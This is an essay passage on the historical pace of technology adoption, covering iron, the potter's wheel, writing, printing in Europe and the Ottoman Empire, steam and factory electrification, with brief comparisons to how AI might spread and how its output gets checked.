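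Small-scale iron smelting seems to have begun in Anatolia, now Turkey, soon after 2000 BC. The physical evidence is slight. At one site, Kaman-Kalehöyük, excavators found iron objects with specks of slag inside and a corroded lump of metalworking waste about 3 cm wide. Merchants' clay tablets from the same period record prices for iron of up to 40 times its weight in silver. In the 13th century BC a king of the Hittites, who ruled much of Anatolia, told an Assyrian king in a letter that his store of good iron had run out, and sent a single blade in the meantime.

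Iron objects became more common after 1200 BC, first in Cyprus and the southern Levant (modern Israel, Jordan and the Palestinian territories), where iron use expanded considerably in the 10th and 9th centuries. Iron was plentiful in parts of central Anatolia and north-west Iran by the 9th century, and Assyrian kings were stockpiling it by the late 8th. Egypt had long had close contact with the Levant, but apparently made little use of smelted iron until the Assyrian invasions of the 7th century. Egypt may be another society that chose to do without a technology it knew about, but few people have studied this. By about 600 BC iron was widely used across the Near East.

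Corrosion may make the delay look longer than it was. Buried iron loses about 4 mm of its surface every thousand years, roughly nine times as much as copper, so many small early pieces must have rusted away. But the tablets are separate evidence that iron was scarce, and rust can't explain a price 40 times that of silver.

Once iron began to spread, it spread fast. According to *Iron and the Iron Age*, its use expanded "at an ever-increasing rate" between the 12th and 9th centuries BC and eventually reached from the Atlantic to the North China Plain. Pare contrasts this with copper, which took millennia to cross western Asia and Europe. The Levant is about 4,000 km from Portugal, so crossing that distance in four centuries would mean an average of 10 km a year, as fast as the highest estimate for the spread of hunter-gatherer pottery. After some six centuries of smelted iron, a forecaster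 in 1300 BC would have had good reason to expect it to remain a luxury.

The acceleration is in how far iron spread, not in what share of tools were made from it. In parts of Europe, no iron appears before the 8th century BC. Pare also warns that excavation is very uneven between countries, and that archaeologists can almost never tell whether an early iron object is made of local or imported metal. Some of the apparent speed may therefore come from trade in finished goods, like the copper adze in Denmark.

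### Why iron took off

For a long time scholars assumed that iron spread because it made better weapons and tools. Pare lists the hardness of the relevant metals on the Vickers scale, which measures how well a material resists denting:

| Metal | Vickers hardness |
|---|---|
| Pure copper, cast | 50 |
| Low-carbon steel, no heat treatment | 100 |
| Bronze with 12% tin, fully hammered | 250 |
| Medium-carbon steel, quenched in water | 550 |
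| High-carbon steel, quenched in water | 800 |

Iron straight from an ancient furnace was usually soft and low in carbon, so a plain iron knife was no better than a good bronze one and could well be worse. To make a better knife than a bronze one, the smith had to add carbon by heating the iron in charcoal for a long time, then cool it suddenly in water.

Few early smiths seem to have both added enough carbon to iron and quenched it. Many early iron objects from the southern Levant contain some carbon, but mostly under 0.3%, which is too little for quenching to harden them. A large study of objects from the region found no quenching. Two early knives from Cyprus may be quenched, although one specialist questions the evidence. A hardened steel pick from Mount Adir, in Israel, was once the most impressive example and was thought to date from the 12th century BC, but it now appears to date from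 the 2nd century BC. Quenching matters most at the cutting edge, which also rusts first, so some of the evidence must have disappeared. Still, the surviving objects suggest that hard steel was more likely a result of iron's popularity than a cause of it.

In 1971 the archaeologist Anthony Snodgrass proposed another explanation, arguing from finds in Greece that shortages of copper and tin had left smiths with little choice but to use iron. Others extended the idea to the whole eastern Mediterranean, where the collapse of many states around 1200 BC could have cut off supplies of tin, some of which may have come from as far away as Central Asia. However, bronzes made in Greece, Cyprus and the southern Levant after the collapse contain no less tin than earlier ones, and Cyprus seems to have produced more copper in the 12th century BC. Brief local shortages could still have pushed individual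 smiths towards iron without leaving any trace.

More recent accounts still attribute the spread of iron to the collapse, but not to the shortage. The fallen palaces and empires had organised much of the long-distance trade in metal. The small states that replaced them could find iron ore nearby and depend less on foreign suppliers. This explanation fits the southern Levant well. At Tell Hammeh, in Jordan, smelters working seasonally made perhaps 50 to 100 kg of iron a year, with no obvious connection to any ruler.

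This explanation fits other regions less well. People in the South Caucasus took up iron even though the collapse did not reach them. On the Black Sea side of that region, copper smelting was already spread among many small groups, so iron did not free anyone from a centralised copper industry. Assyria was an expanding empire when it used iron in enormous quantities.

Better furnaces may have given smiths a larger and more reliable supply of iron, which might explain why it came into wide use in such different societies. This explanation is at least as plausible as the others, but it is very hard to test because archaeologists have found no substantial remains of iron smelting in the Near East from before 1000 BC, and so have no early furnaces to compare with later ones.

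### Potter's wheels that saved little time

How much labour the potter's wheel saves depends on how the potter uses it. In throwing, the potter shapes a lump of clay using the force of the spinning wheel. This is fast, but it can take up to ten years of observation and practice to master. A potter can also build a rough pot from coils of clay by hand and use the wheel only to thin and finish it. This saves little time because most of the handwork remains.

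Finished pots from the two methods can look much the same, with horizontal ridges left by the potter's fingers, and telling them apart often takes close study of the surface or an X-ray. *Radiocarbon approaches for mapping technological change*, by de Groot and Bloxam, explains that the earliest wheels in Mesopotamia and the southern Levant were used to finish coiled pots. Potters used them for a few types of vessel that elites wanted, and overall output did not rise. Dating mass production in these regions from the first wheel-made pot would therefore place it too early.

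De Groot and Bloxam used 576 radiocarbon dates from 158 sites to trace the spread of the potter's wheel through Spain and Portugal in the first millennium BC. Locally produced wheel-made pottery first appears between 1000 and 800 BC on the southern and south-western coasts, where Phoenician traders from the eastern Mediterranean were setting up workshops. These workshops made fine tableware and large numbers of storage jars for trade, so in this case the wheel did accompany large-scale production.

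The potter's wheel did not replace making pots by hand. Excavators counted the handmade and wheel-made fragments from 31 phases of occupation, and all 31 had some that were handmade. Some phases from after 400 BC had only handmade pottery. In central Iberia, wheel-made pottery became the more common kind for about two centuries after 400 BC, but in the north it never did. Cooks may have preferred handmade pots.

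People in the north-west imported wheel-made pots long before they made any. De Groot and Bloxam consider several possible reasons. Communities there lived in small hillforts that supplied most of their own needs, and they may have preferred wooden containers. They may have had no potters to learn from. Or they may have avoided specialised workshops on purpose, because a surplus could have given some households power over others. De Groot and Bloxam cannot tell which is right, and they leave open whether anyone made a conscious choice.

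The sample probably overstates how long handmade pottery dominated. Archaeologists can often date wheel-made pottery by its style, so they are less likely to pay for radiocarbon dates at sites that have it. Radiocarbon is also nearly useless for ordering events between about 800 and 400 BC, because changes in the atmosphere gave samples from that period almost the same radiocarbon age. Much of the wheel's spread into the interior happened then, so the study can't show how fast it was.

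### A leap in the Wadi Arabah

Some ancient technologies did change abruptly. In *Ancient technology and punctuated change* (2019), Ben-Yosef, Liss and colleagues studied copper smelting in the Wadi Arabah, a desert valley between Israel and Jordan with two large copper-producing areas about 100 km apart. They measured the copper left in the slag, which falls as smelting becomes more efficient. They had more than 150 samples from between 1300 and 800 BC, according to Popular Archaeology's *A technological ‘leap’ in the Edomite Kingdom during the 10th century BCE* (2019). Smelting improved gradually for about three centuries. Then, in the late 10th century BC, it became much more efficient at the same time across some 2,000 square kilometres.

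With around 30 samples per century, the "leap" could have taken a few decades. That is still much faster than the seven or eight centuries copper working took to become regular in Central Europe. But the people of the Wadi Arabah were already smelting copper on a large scale, so they had the ore, furnaces and skills and only needed to change how they used them. The leap is therefore a poor guide to how fast a technology reaches people who have never used it, though a better one to how fast experienced users can improve.

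Ben-Yosef and colleagues connect the leap with the rise of the kingdom of Edom. A change that happened everywhere at once suggests that someone coordinated the industry, but the slag is not enough to tell who did. *Copper technology in the Arabah during the Iron Age* describes a prevailing view that Egypt played a central part.

The same work estimates how much slag the industry produced, and most of the growth came before the leap. The total rose almost tenfold, from about 1,600 tons in 1200–1150 BC to 15,600 tons in 1000–950 BC. By 900–850 BC, after the leap, it had risen only about half as much again, to 23,000 tons. Slag is an imperfect measure of output, since better smelting gets more copper from the same ore, but the industry seems to have become big first and efficient later. It shut down quite suddenly towards the end of the 9th century BC, even though its smelting was the most efficient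 the valley had seen.

### Teachers, supply and social fit

The dates below show how long each technology was known before it was widely used. The iron dates are for the southern Levant, one of the earliest regions to use iron widely.

| Technology | First appearance | Common or regular use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, Central Europe | Imported objects, c. 4500 BC | Regular working, c. 3800–3700 BC | 700–800 years |
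| Farming, north of the loess | Animals and cereals, c. 4100 BC | Cereals important, 4000–3500 BC | 100–600 years |
| Smelted iron, Near East | Anatolia, soon after 2000 BC | Southern Levant, 10th–9th century BC | About 1,000 years |
| Potter's wheel, central Iberia | Some time in 800–400 BC | More common than handmade, after 400 BC | Unknown, perhaps up to 400 years |

Averaging these gaps into a base rate would be a mistake because the dates measure different things. The dates for copper mark when smiths began to work it regularly, not how many people owned any. The date for farming marks a change in diet, and the one for the wheel comes from comparing two kinds of pot. The table does support the more modest conclusion that a first appearance alone is very weak evidence that common use will follow soon.

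A shortage of teachers probably explains part of the delay. Metalworking combines many skills, from choosing ore and building crucibles to mixing alloys and making moulds, and few of them can be worked out from a finished axe. In *The Transmission of Early Bronze Technology to Thailand* (2009), White and Hamilton argue that people with no experience of metal could hardly have learned all this without direct instruction. They date the first bronze at Ban Chiang, in north-east Thailand, to around 2000 BC. Bronze-working there was already well developed, with no sign of earlier experiments, as one would expect if trained metalworkers had brought the craft with them. But the case rests on 26 objects and fragments from the earliest levels, and other archaeologists put the arrival of bronze later.

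Supply also matters and is often easier to check. Copper working in Central Europe increased when there were producers in Slovakia and then in the Alps, and farming moved north when farmers had crops suited to the soil there. But iron ore had always been abundant, so a lack of raw material cannot have delayed iron's adoption.

Social fit is the hardest of these to assess. In *Archaeomaterials, Innovation, and Technological Change* (2020), Erb-Satullo describes a common view among archaeologists that people adopt inventions that suit, or can be adapted to, their existing trade, social structure and beliefs, and may reject others outright. He says this approach better explains why old practices last than why people eventually abandon them. It is also circular if the only evidence that a technology did not fit is that people did not use it. The Lengyel case partly avoids this problem because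 the north-western communities also showed little interest in seashells and obsidian. Even so, an observer in 4600 BC who understood their tastes perfectly would also have needed to foresee that axes would soon become a status symbol.

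## Writing and printing: how skills and institutions set the pace

Writing is probably the closest ancient equivalent to AI, because it handles information, while farming, pottery and metalworking produce physical goods. People invented it independently only a few times. It appeared in Mesopotamia a little before 3200 BC, in Egypt at about the same time, in China by about 1200 BC, and in Mexico and Central America during the first millennium BC. The Egyptians, though, may have got the idea from Mesopotamia. Almost everyone else borrowed a script or invented one after seeing somebody else's.

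### Scripts spread faster than reading

For centuries writing was mainly a tool for administrators. The earliest Mesopotamian tablets are mostly accounts of grain, animals and labour, along with word lists that trainee scribes copied. Literature appears only around 2600 BC. The script had several hundred signs in common use, which took years to learn, and few people outside temples and palaces had much reason to learn them.

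The alphabet was far easier to learn than earlier scripts. Speakers of a Semitic language devised one in the early second millennium BC, probably in Egypt or Sinai. It had about 30 signs or fewer, each for a single consonant. Very little alphabetic writing survives from the next several centuries, although some may have been on materials that rotted. Phoenician traders later carried their version around the Mediterranean, and by about 750 BC Greeks had adapted it and added vowels.

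A script reaches a society once a few people there can write. The literacy rate measures how widely people have adopted it, and it stayed low long after the alphabet arrived.

| People | Date | Estimated literacy | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek and Roman adults | Antiquity | Around 10%, disputed | Inference from inscriptions, schools and use of scribes |
| Western Europeans | 16th century | 10–30% | Historians' estimates for different countries |
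| English men | 1641–44 | About 30% | Signatures on a loyalty oath |
| Ottoman subjects | About 1800 | 2–3% | Historians' general view, with no systematic study |
| English bridegrooms | About 1840 | About 67% | Signatures in marriage registers |

The English figures are the most reliable, but they show only who could sign their name. Many people who signed with a cross could probably read, because schools taught reading before writing. Some who signed their name could write little else. The ancient and Ottoman figures are closer to informed guesses.

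An easy script helps people learn to read, but the difficulty of a script cannot be the main limit on literacy. Nearly all Japanese adults can read today, even though their script uses about 2,000 common characters. The Greeks had an alphabet of about two dozen letters for centuries without approaching that level of literacy. Japan has compulsory schooling and jobs that require reading.

### How Greece lost writing

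Greeks wrote before they had the alphabet. From around 1400 BC, officials in the palaces of Crete and mainland Greece kept accounts in Linear B, a script with about 90 signs for syllables. Their tablets list sheep, wool, oil, chariots and workers' rations. Archaeologists have found no correspondence or literature in Linear B. When the palaces burned down around 1200 BC, the script disappeared, and no Greek writing survives from the mainland for roughly 400 years after that.

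The likely explanation is that only a few officials could write, and they all worked for the palaces. Once the palaces were gone, nobody had a reason to pay scribes or train new ones. A related script survived on Cyprus, where people had written on a wider range of objects and depended less on palaces. But the evidence is incomplete, since the tablets were unbaked clay and survived only because the fires hardened them. Greeks could have written other things on materials that perished.

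A logistic curve cannot represent this kind of loss, because it only rises. Such loss was probably a greater danger for Linear B than for a technology with many users and employers.

### Presses in 205 cities

Printing left a much more detailed record than writing. Johannes Gutenberg set up Europe's first press with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450, and librarians have catalogued nearly every surviving book from the next 50 years, usually with where and when it was printed. In *Information Technology and Economic Change*, Dittmar (2011) combined a British Library catalogue of 27,873 of these books with two histories of printing. He found 205 cities that had a press by 1500, with an average adoption date of 1476.

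Whether that counts as fast adoption depends on the denominator:

| Measure | Share with a press by 1500 |
|---|---|
| Cities that reached 5,000 people at any time from 1000 to 1800 | 11% |
| Cities with known populations in both 1500 and 1600 | 30% |
| The 100 largest cities | 60% |
| Urban population of the cities with known populations | 58% |

The first measure understates how far printing had spread, because many of those places were still villages in 1500. Surveys of AI raise the same problem. If large firms adopt first, the share of workers whose employer uses AI will be higher than the share of firms that use it. The spread of printing also varied widely by country, from 21% of cities in Switzerland to 2% in England, where only three cities had a press.

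Growth seems to have slowed afterwards. *New media, firms, ideas, and growth* (Dittmar, 2013) covers more than 7,000 printing firms in just over 300 cities between 1450 and 1600. The two datasets differ, but they suggest that printing took up to a century to reach another hundred or so cities.

As with copper, printing spread through people who already knew the craft. The first printers across Europe were almost all Germans who had trained in Mainz or learned from someone who had. The hardest part was casting type from the right mixture of lead, tin and antimony, and nobody published instructions until 1540. Equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in 4 to 10 years, so most printers needed a backer. But printing was too new for the guilds to have rules against it. The scribes' guild in Paris did delay it, but only for about 20 years.

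### Did the press make cities grow?

Economists have found no evidence that the printing press raised national productivity or income, just as they found little evidence of gains from computers until the mid-1990s. Dittmar looked for an effect on city populations instead, because city-level incomes are mostly unknown and successful cities attracted migrants. The press could plausibly have helped cities grow through the hundreds of different manuals that printers sold to teach merchants arithmetic, bookkeeping and currency conversion. The first known manual appeared in Treviso, near Venice, in 1478.

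Between 1500 and 1600, cities with an early printing press grew about 20 percentage points more than cities without one. The difference is almost the same after adjusting for size, ports, rivers, universities and other characteristics. The cities with an early press had no clear growth advantage in the century before 1500.

But printers may have picked cities that were about to grow anyway. To deal with this, Dittmar used distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects which cities got a press but has no other effect on their growth. The method has three steps:

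1. **Measure how distance affected adoption.** Doubling a city's distance from Mainz lowered its chance of having a press by about 4 percentage points.
2. **Measure how distance affected growth.** Doubling the distance lowered growth from 1500 to 1600 by about 2%.
3. **Divide the second effect by the first.** If distance mattered only through presses, a 4-point drop in the chance of having one cost 2% of growth, so a press was worth roughly 50%.

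A press made a city about 78% larger in 1600 than it would otherwise have been. Dittmar concludes that printing accounted for between 18% and 68% of European city growth in the century to 1600. The lower estimate uses the ordinary comparison, and the higher one uses distance from Mainz.

The higher figure is very uncertain. Based on the published standard error, the 95% range for the effect of a press runs from about 1% to 215%. The figure also depends on the assumption that distance from Mainz was unrelated to city growth before printing. Dittmar finds no statistically significant relationship between 1400 and 1500, but the estimate for that century is larger than the one for the next century and is insignificant only because its standard error is large. An earlier version of the study, which compared cities within the same country, found a relationship in the opposite direction, also insignificant.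 The data therefore cannot rule out that cities near Mainz were already growing faster.

As a further check, Dittmar repeated the calculation with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and found no significant effect. This support is weaker than it seems, because the estimate using distance from Paris implies that a press would have wiped out nearly all of a city's population. Step 3 produces such extreme estimates when it divides by a number close to zero.

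Most of the benefit also went to ports. Among the 202 cities with the fullest records, ports with presses grew far more than other ports, but there were only 16 such ports. Inland, the advantage was about 10% and could easily have been zero. Germany and Italy had the most printing cities, yet printing cities there grew only 4 and 2 percentage points more than their neighbours. Since cities grew mainly through migration, some of the gain may have come from people leaving towns without a press, in which case printing would account for a smaller share of total growth. The study is decent evidence that some trading cities benefited from printing, but its 68% figure is not a good base rate for an information technology's effect on an economy.

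### Printing in Istanbul

The Ottoman Empire had presses almost as early as much of Europe, but Muslims did not use them to print in their own languages until the 1720s. Jewish refugees from Spain and Portugal opened a Hebrew press in Istanbul in 1493, and Armenians followed in the 1560s. Christians in Aleppo printed an Arabic psalter in 1706. In 1727 the sultan permitted İbrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam, to print in Ottoman Turkish, which used Arabic script. Müteferrika's first book came out in 1729.

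Printers in Istanbul then produced very little. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, counts 24 books and about 13,000 copies between 1727 and 1800, or fewer than 200 copies a year. European printers had produced an estimated 15 to 20 million copies in their first 50 years.

*A New Narrative of Premodern Afro-Eurasian Printing* (Richardson, 2022) describes a culture of printing in Arabic script in the Abbasid Empire from 900 to about 1430, which began with Islamic religious texts. This makes it unlikely that reverence for the script ruled out printing, and it may be another case of a technology that people adopted and later abandoned. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (Sabev, 2025) also identifies block-printed tax receipts from the 1690s, made either for the government or as forgeries.

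Nobody has found the two decrees traditionally used to explain why printing in Arabic script came late to the Ottoman Empire. Two sultans are said to have banned it, in 1485 and 1515, on pain of death. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traces the story to a rumour in early modern Europe, which Ottoman writers picked up in the 19th century. A decree of 1588, discussed in *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople* (Leber, 2025), let two Italian merchants import books printed in Arabic.

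Some economists think rulers restricted printing even if those decrees never existed. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, argue that sultans relied on religious scholars to persuade people that they should pay their taxes. The scholars' influence came from teaching in person, so cheap books would have weakened it. In their model, the ruler's revenue is

R = β₀S₀θ exp(γθ)

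- **S₀** is what the economy produces without the technology.
- **β₀** is the share of output that the ruler would collect if the technology had no effect on legitimacy.
- **θ** is how productively the ruler lets people use the technology, from 1 (not at all) up to its best possible use.
- **γ** is its effect on the ruler's legitimacy, which is negative if the technology undermines it.

When γ is negative, a higher θ increases output but reduces the share the ruler collects. Revenue peaks at θ = −1/γ. If γ is −0.5, the ruler maximizes revenue by allowing uses up to θ = 2 and blocking the rest. If γ is below −1, revenue peaks before θ = 1, so the ruler bans the technology completely.

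The model can explain why the same sultans adopted firearms within decades, since guns strengthened the army that helped to collect taxes. It also fits the timing of the permission to print, because religious scholars had lost much of their standing by the 18th century. But nobody has measured γ. Coşgel and colleagues infer that printing threatened the sultans from the sultans' apparent restrictions on it, which are part of what the model is supposed to explain. The model also does not explain why presses produced so few books once printing was legal.

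It is also unclear whether the scholars opposed printing. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) shows that senior religious judges restarted the press after Müteferrika's death and that calligraphers helped design printed books. This evidence all dates from after 1727, so we can infer little from it about attitudes in 1500.

The argument that copyists held back printing is even weaker. One 17th-century visitor reported 80,000 of them in Istanbul, which Ayalon points out would have been about a third of the city's breadwinners. They may not even have had a guild. European copyists had the same reason to resist printing and failed to stop it.

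Sabev (2018), in *Waiting for Müteferrika*, blames the delay mainly on the lack of a capable printer whom the authorities trusted. Trust may well have mattered, but Istanbul had had working printers for more than two centuries.

Weak demand is the best explanation for why Müteferrika had no successful imitators after 1727, even though he had a press and permission to print. Ottoman wages were lower than in north-western Europe, few people could read, and students traditionally learned a text by reading it aloud to a teacher. Ayalon objects that most Europeans were illiterate too. A stronger objection is that Istanbul had about 800,000 people in the late 17th century, by Ayalon's figure, so even 2% literacy would mean 16,000 readers. The average European printing city in 1500 had only about 24,000 inhabitants, including those who couldn't read.

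So Istanbul probably had enough readers for a press, but many of them wanted works of Islamic law, theology and commentary on the Qur'an, which Müteferrika's permit excluded. The government lifted the ban on religious subjects in 1802. In the decade after 1831, Ottoman presses published 278 books, but only 60 were religious, so the ban cannot have been the whole problem. By then the state had become the large customer that Müteferrika never had, buying schoolbooks and printing newspapers and official documents.

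### Learning to read and learning to check

In Europe the press reached most of the largest cities within 50 years, but reading took centuries to spread. A rough but common estimate is that about 10% of English men could sign their names in 1500. If that is right, reaching 90% took nearly 400 years. Hybrid maize in Iowa went from 10% to 90% adoption in about four years. Most people learn to read as children, so even with good schools the adult rate rises only as each generation replaces the last. Farming spread in a similar way, as farmers' children grew up and moved to new land.

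People who could not read could still use print. During the Reformation, preachers and literate neighbours read Protestant pamphlets aloud, and printers sold pictures mocking the pope. One person could read to a whole marketplace, so counting readers would understate how many people print affected, although the listeners depended on whoever was reading.

An AI chatbot takes requests in ordinary language, so most adults can use one on the first day, and many who cannot read can talk to it. This removes most of the barrier that kept literacy so far behind the spread of printing, which is a good reason to expect the share of people using AI to rise much faster than literacy did. Writing and printing may be a better guide to the scale of AI's effects than to their speed.

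Using an AI's answer safely can still take a skill the user lacks. Someone who knows no Portuguese can ask for a contract in Portuguese but cannot tell whether a clause is wrong. Ottoman officials faced a similar problem with the printing press. When they licensed Müteferrika, they appointed three judges to check his books for mistakes and a sheikh to oversee the proofreading. A 1789 decree stressed that printing depended on learned people who could correct the texts.

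This limit should be much looser than the one on literacy, because many people can already check the work. An accountant can review AI-written accounts without retraining. Some work is also easy to check without an expert, such as a program that can be run against tests. Checking will matter most where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, and where reviewing the work takes nearly as long as doing it. In those jobs, a firm could adopt AI this year but use it for little until it has enough people, or good enough software, to check the results.

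## Steam, electricity and the rebuilding of workplaces

American factories began using electric motors in 1883, but the surge in output that economists attribute to them came in the 1920s. Steam took even longer to affect output. In both cases, owners could buy the machine decades before they had the cheap power, buildings and working methods that made it profitable.

### A century to replace water

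Thomas Newcomen built the first successful steam pump in 1712, to drain a coal mine in the English Midlands. It burned so much coal that it made sense mainly at collieries, where coal was cheap. Britain had roughly 100 such engines by the early 1730s. By 1800, according to a count by the historians John Kanefsky and John Robey, builders had put up around 2,200 steam engines of all kinds. Fewer than 500 came from James Watt's firm, although Watt had patented a much more efficient design in 1769.

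These counts treat a small pump and a large mill engine alike, so horsepower is a better measure. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, gives estimates for Britain based on Kanefsky's research:

| Year | Steam (hp) | Water (hp) | Wind (hp) | Steam's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 | 6% |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 15,000 | 21% |
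| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | 20,000 | 47% |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 10,000 | 90% |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | 5,000 | 98% |

Between 1760 and 1800, Britain added more water power than steam power, and it had more water power in 1870 than in 1830. Steam's share took about 95 years to rise from 10% to 90%, assuming it rose smoothly between the dates in the table. Hybrid maize made the same rise in four years in Iowa and twelve in New York.

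Staying with water power was mostly a sensible choice for mill owners, because steam remained expensive. In a Manchester textile mill, a steam horsepower cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. The cost then fell to £13 in 1850, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910.

Much of that fall came from using steam at higher pressure, which gets more work out of the same coal but needs a stronger boiler. Watt's engines had burned 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour. High-pressure engines needed about 5 pounds in the mid-19th century and 2 by the early 20th. As with hybrid maize, the people with the most to gain adopted first. Cornish tin mines, where coal was expensive, adopted high pressure early in the 19th century. Lancashire mills had cheap coal and needed very reliable power, so switching did not pay until a better boiler appeared in the early 1840s.

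Steamships replaced sailing ships route by route for a similar reason. A ship first crossed the Atlantic under continuous steam power in 1838, but early steamships had to fill much of their hold with coal, which left less room for cargo on longer voyages. In 1870 steam was economic for voyages of up to about 3,500 miles. By the 1890s, more efficient engines had made it economic from Britain to California and the Far East. Someone who knew how much fuel ships' engines used and how long each route was could have predicted roughly the order in which sail would disappear.

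### How much growth came from steam

In a later version of the study, Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, estimates how much steam added to the growth of British output per worker. His method, growth accounting, adds up two effects. These are the figures for stationary engines (those in mines and mills) from 1870 to 1910:

- **More steam power per worker.** Horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year, and steam engines earned about 2.2% of national income. Multiplying the two gives 0.09 percentage points of growth a year.
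- **Cheaper steam power.** After inflation, the annual cost of a horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4.00. Saving £3.90 on each of 9.66 million horsepower comes to 1.84% of GDP, or about 0.05 points a year over 40 years.

Together they come to 0.14 points a year. Crafts made similar calculations for railways and steamships.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total (percentage points a year) |
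|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Steam's contribution peaked about a century after Watt's patent. It added almost nothing during the classic decades of the Industrial Revolution because so little steam power was in use. In 1830, steam engines made up only about 1.5% of Britain's capital stock.

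Over half of steam's peak contribution to growth came from railways. The first major line, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830, and by 1855 railway capital equalled 30% of GDP. A forecaster who extrapolated from the number of mill engines in 1800 would have missed the use of steam that mattered most for growth over the following 70 years.

Crafts calls steam's effect modest, and it never reached the 0.68 percentage points a year that computing and communications technology added to growth in the United States between 1974 and 1990. But his earlier figures imply that British output per worker grew only about 1.15% a year between 1831 and 1873, so at its peak steam would have accounted for roughly a third of the growth.

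The estimates leave out spillovers, such as the benefits industry got from clustering in large towns once engines could supply smooth, plentiful power. Crafts thinks spillovers were negligible before 1850 and could have been substantial afterwards. Including them would make steam's effect larger, but it would still come late.

### From one engine to a motor on every machine

Electricity's effect on factories depended more on rebuilding the workplace. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) uses the writings of American engineers and manufacturers of the time to reconstruct the change.

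In most 19th-century factories, a single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, no matter how few machines were running, and turning them used between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. A breakdown could stop the whole factory. Belts also ran between floors through holes that let fires spread.

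Electrification went through three stages:

1. **A motor in place of the engine.** The shafts and belts stayed. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, electricity came by wire from a dam upriver, and one motor turned the shafts for 1,200 looms. The mill could now use a distant source of power, but the shop floor worked as before.
2. **A motor for each group of machines.** General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors by the early 1890s, each turning a fairly short shaft. A manager could switch off an idle department, and related machines could stand together. This "group drive" typically saved 20 to 25% of the coal.
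3. **A motor on each machine.** Engineers called this "unit drive". It removed the shafts altogether, and it became the most common system only during the late 1910s and the 1920s.

The energy savings hardly mattered because fuel or purchased electricity usually made up only 0.5 to 3% of production costs. Saving a quarter of that expense lowered total costs by less than 1%. Unit drive also cost more to install than group drive. Each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, so a factory needed five to seven times as much motor capacity.

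Manufacturers gained far more from rearranging their factories. They could place machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved shorter distances. Cranes could travel through the space where belts had hung. Roofs no longer had to support heavy shafting, so they could have skylights. Operators could control the speed of each machine more precisely, and a growing firm could extend its building without rehanging the shafts. The US Government Printing Office found room for forty more presses in the same floor area.

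In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 to 30% with the same space, machinery and workers. These reports probably overstate the typical gain, because they came from firms that had chosen electricity and were satisfied enough with the results to describe them at engineering meetings.

Engineers understood most of these advantages by about 1900, but unit drive took another two decades to become common. One obstacle was that toolmakers still designed machines for belts. In 1904, several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their models for individual motors. The cheapest and simplest motors also could not change speed well, which limited their use until factories had more specialised machines.

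Getting electricity was another obstacle. In 1909 factories generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity, which many small firms could not afford to do. By 1919 utilities supplied 57%, thanks to large steam turbines and long-distance transmission. Some utilities also supplied expertise. Detroit Edison, for example, offered to lend manufacturers motors and provide engineers to install them at no charge.

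Finally, few owners wanted to scrap equipment that still worked. The new layouts were easiest to adopt in a new building, so their spread depended partly on how quickly firms built factories. A shoe factory in Maine was still using an electric motor to turn its old line shafts in 1962.

### The surge of the 1920s

The table compares the share of factory machinery's power that came from electric motors with output per hour of work in US manufacturing.

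| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 0.5% | 127 |
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 |

The electric share was about 11% in 1904. At its average pace from 1904 to 1929, it would take about 33 years to go from 10% to 90%, a third of the time steam needed. Output per hour grew by only 1.1% a year from 1909 to 1919, when the electric share more than doubled. Growth in output per hour then rose to 5.6% a year in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first commercial power stations.

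The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Economists were puzzled that computers seemed to be everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and David replied that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of dynamos, the machines that generate electricity. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), he notes that some delay follows from arithmetic alone.

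A simple version of the arithmetic goes as follows. Suppose a new method cuts costs by a fraction g, and a share s of production uses it. Average cost, relative to the old method, is then 1 − gs, and productivity grows at the rate

g × (ds/dt) / (1 − gs)

On a logistic curve that rises to 100%, the share s grows fastest at 50%. Productivity growth peaks slightly later because the denominator keeps shrinking as s rises. If g is 25%, the peak comes when s reaches about 54%. American factories reached 53% electric power in 1919, so the surge began almost exactly when this formula predicts.

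The formula does much worse on the size of the surge. Given a 25% saving and the actual pace at which electric power spread, it predicts that productivity growth would peak at about 1% a year, far below what happened. This may be partly because the electric share counts all motors alike, including those that merely turned old shafts. Unit drive probably brought most of the gains, and it may have spread much faster in the 1920s than the electric share rose. Nobody collected comprehensive figures on which factories used it, so Devine infers the timing from engineers' debates, the design of machines and the growth of utilities.

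David's 1990 article attributed only about half of the acceleration to the growth of electric motors that drove factory machinery, and that estimate was based on a statistical association across industries.

### High wages, and other countries

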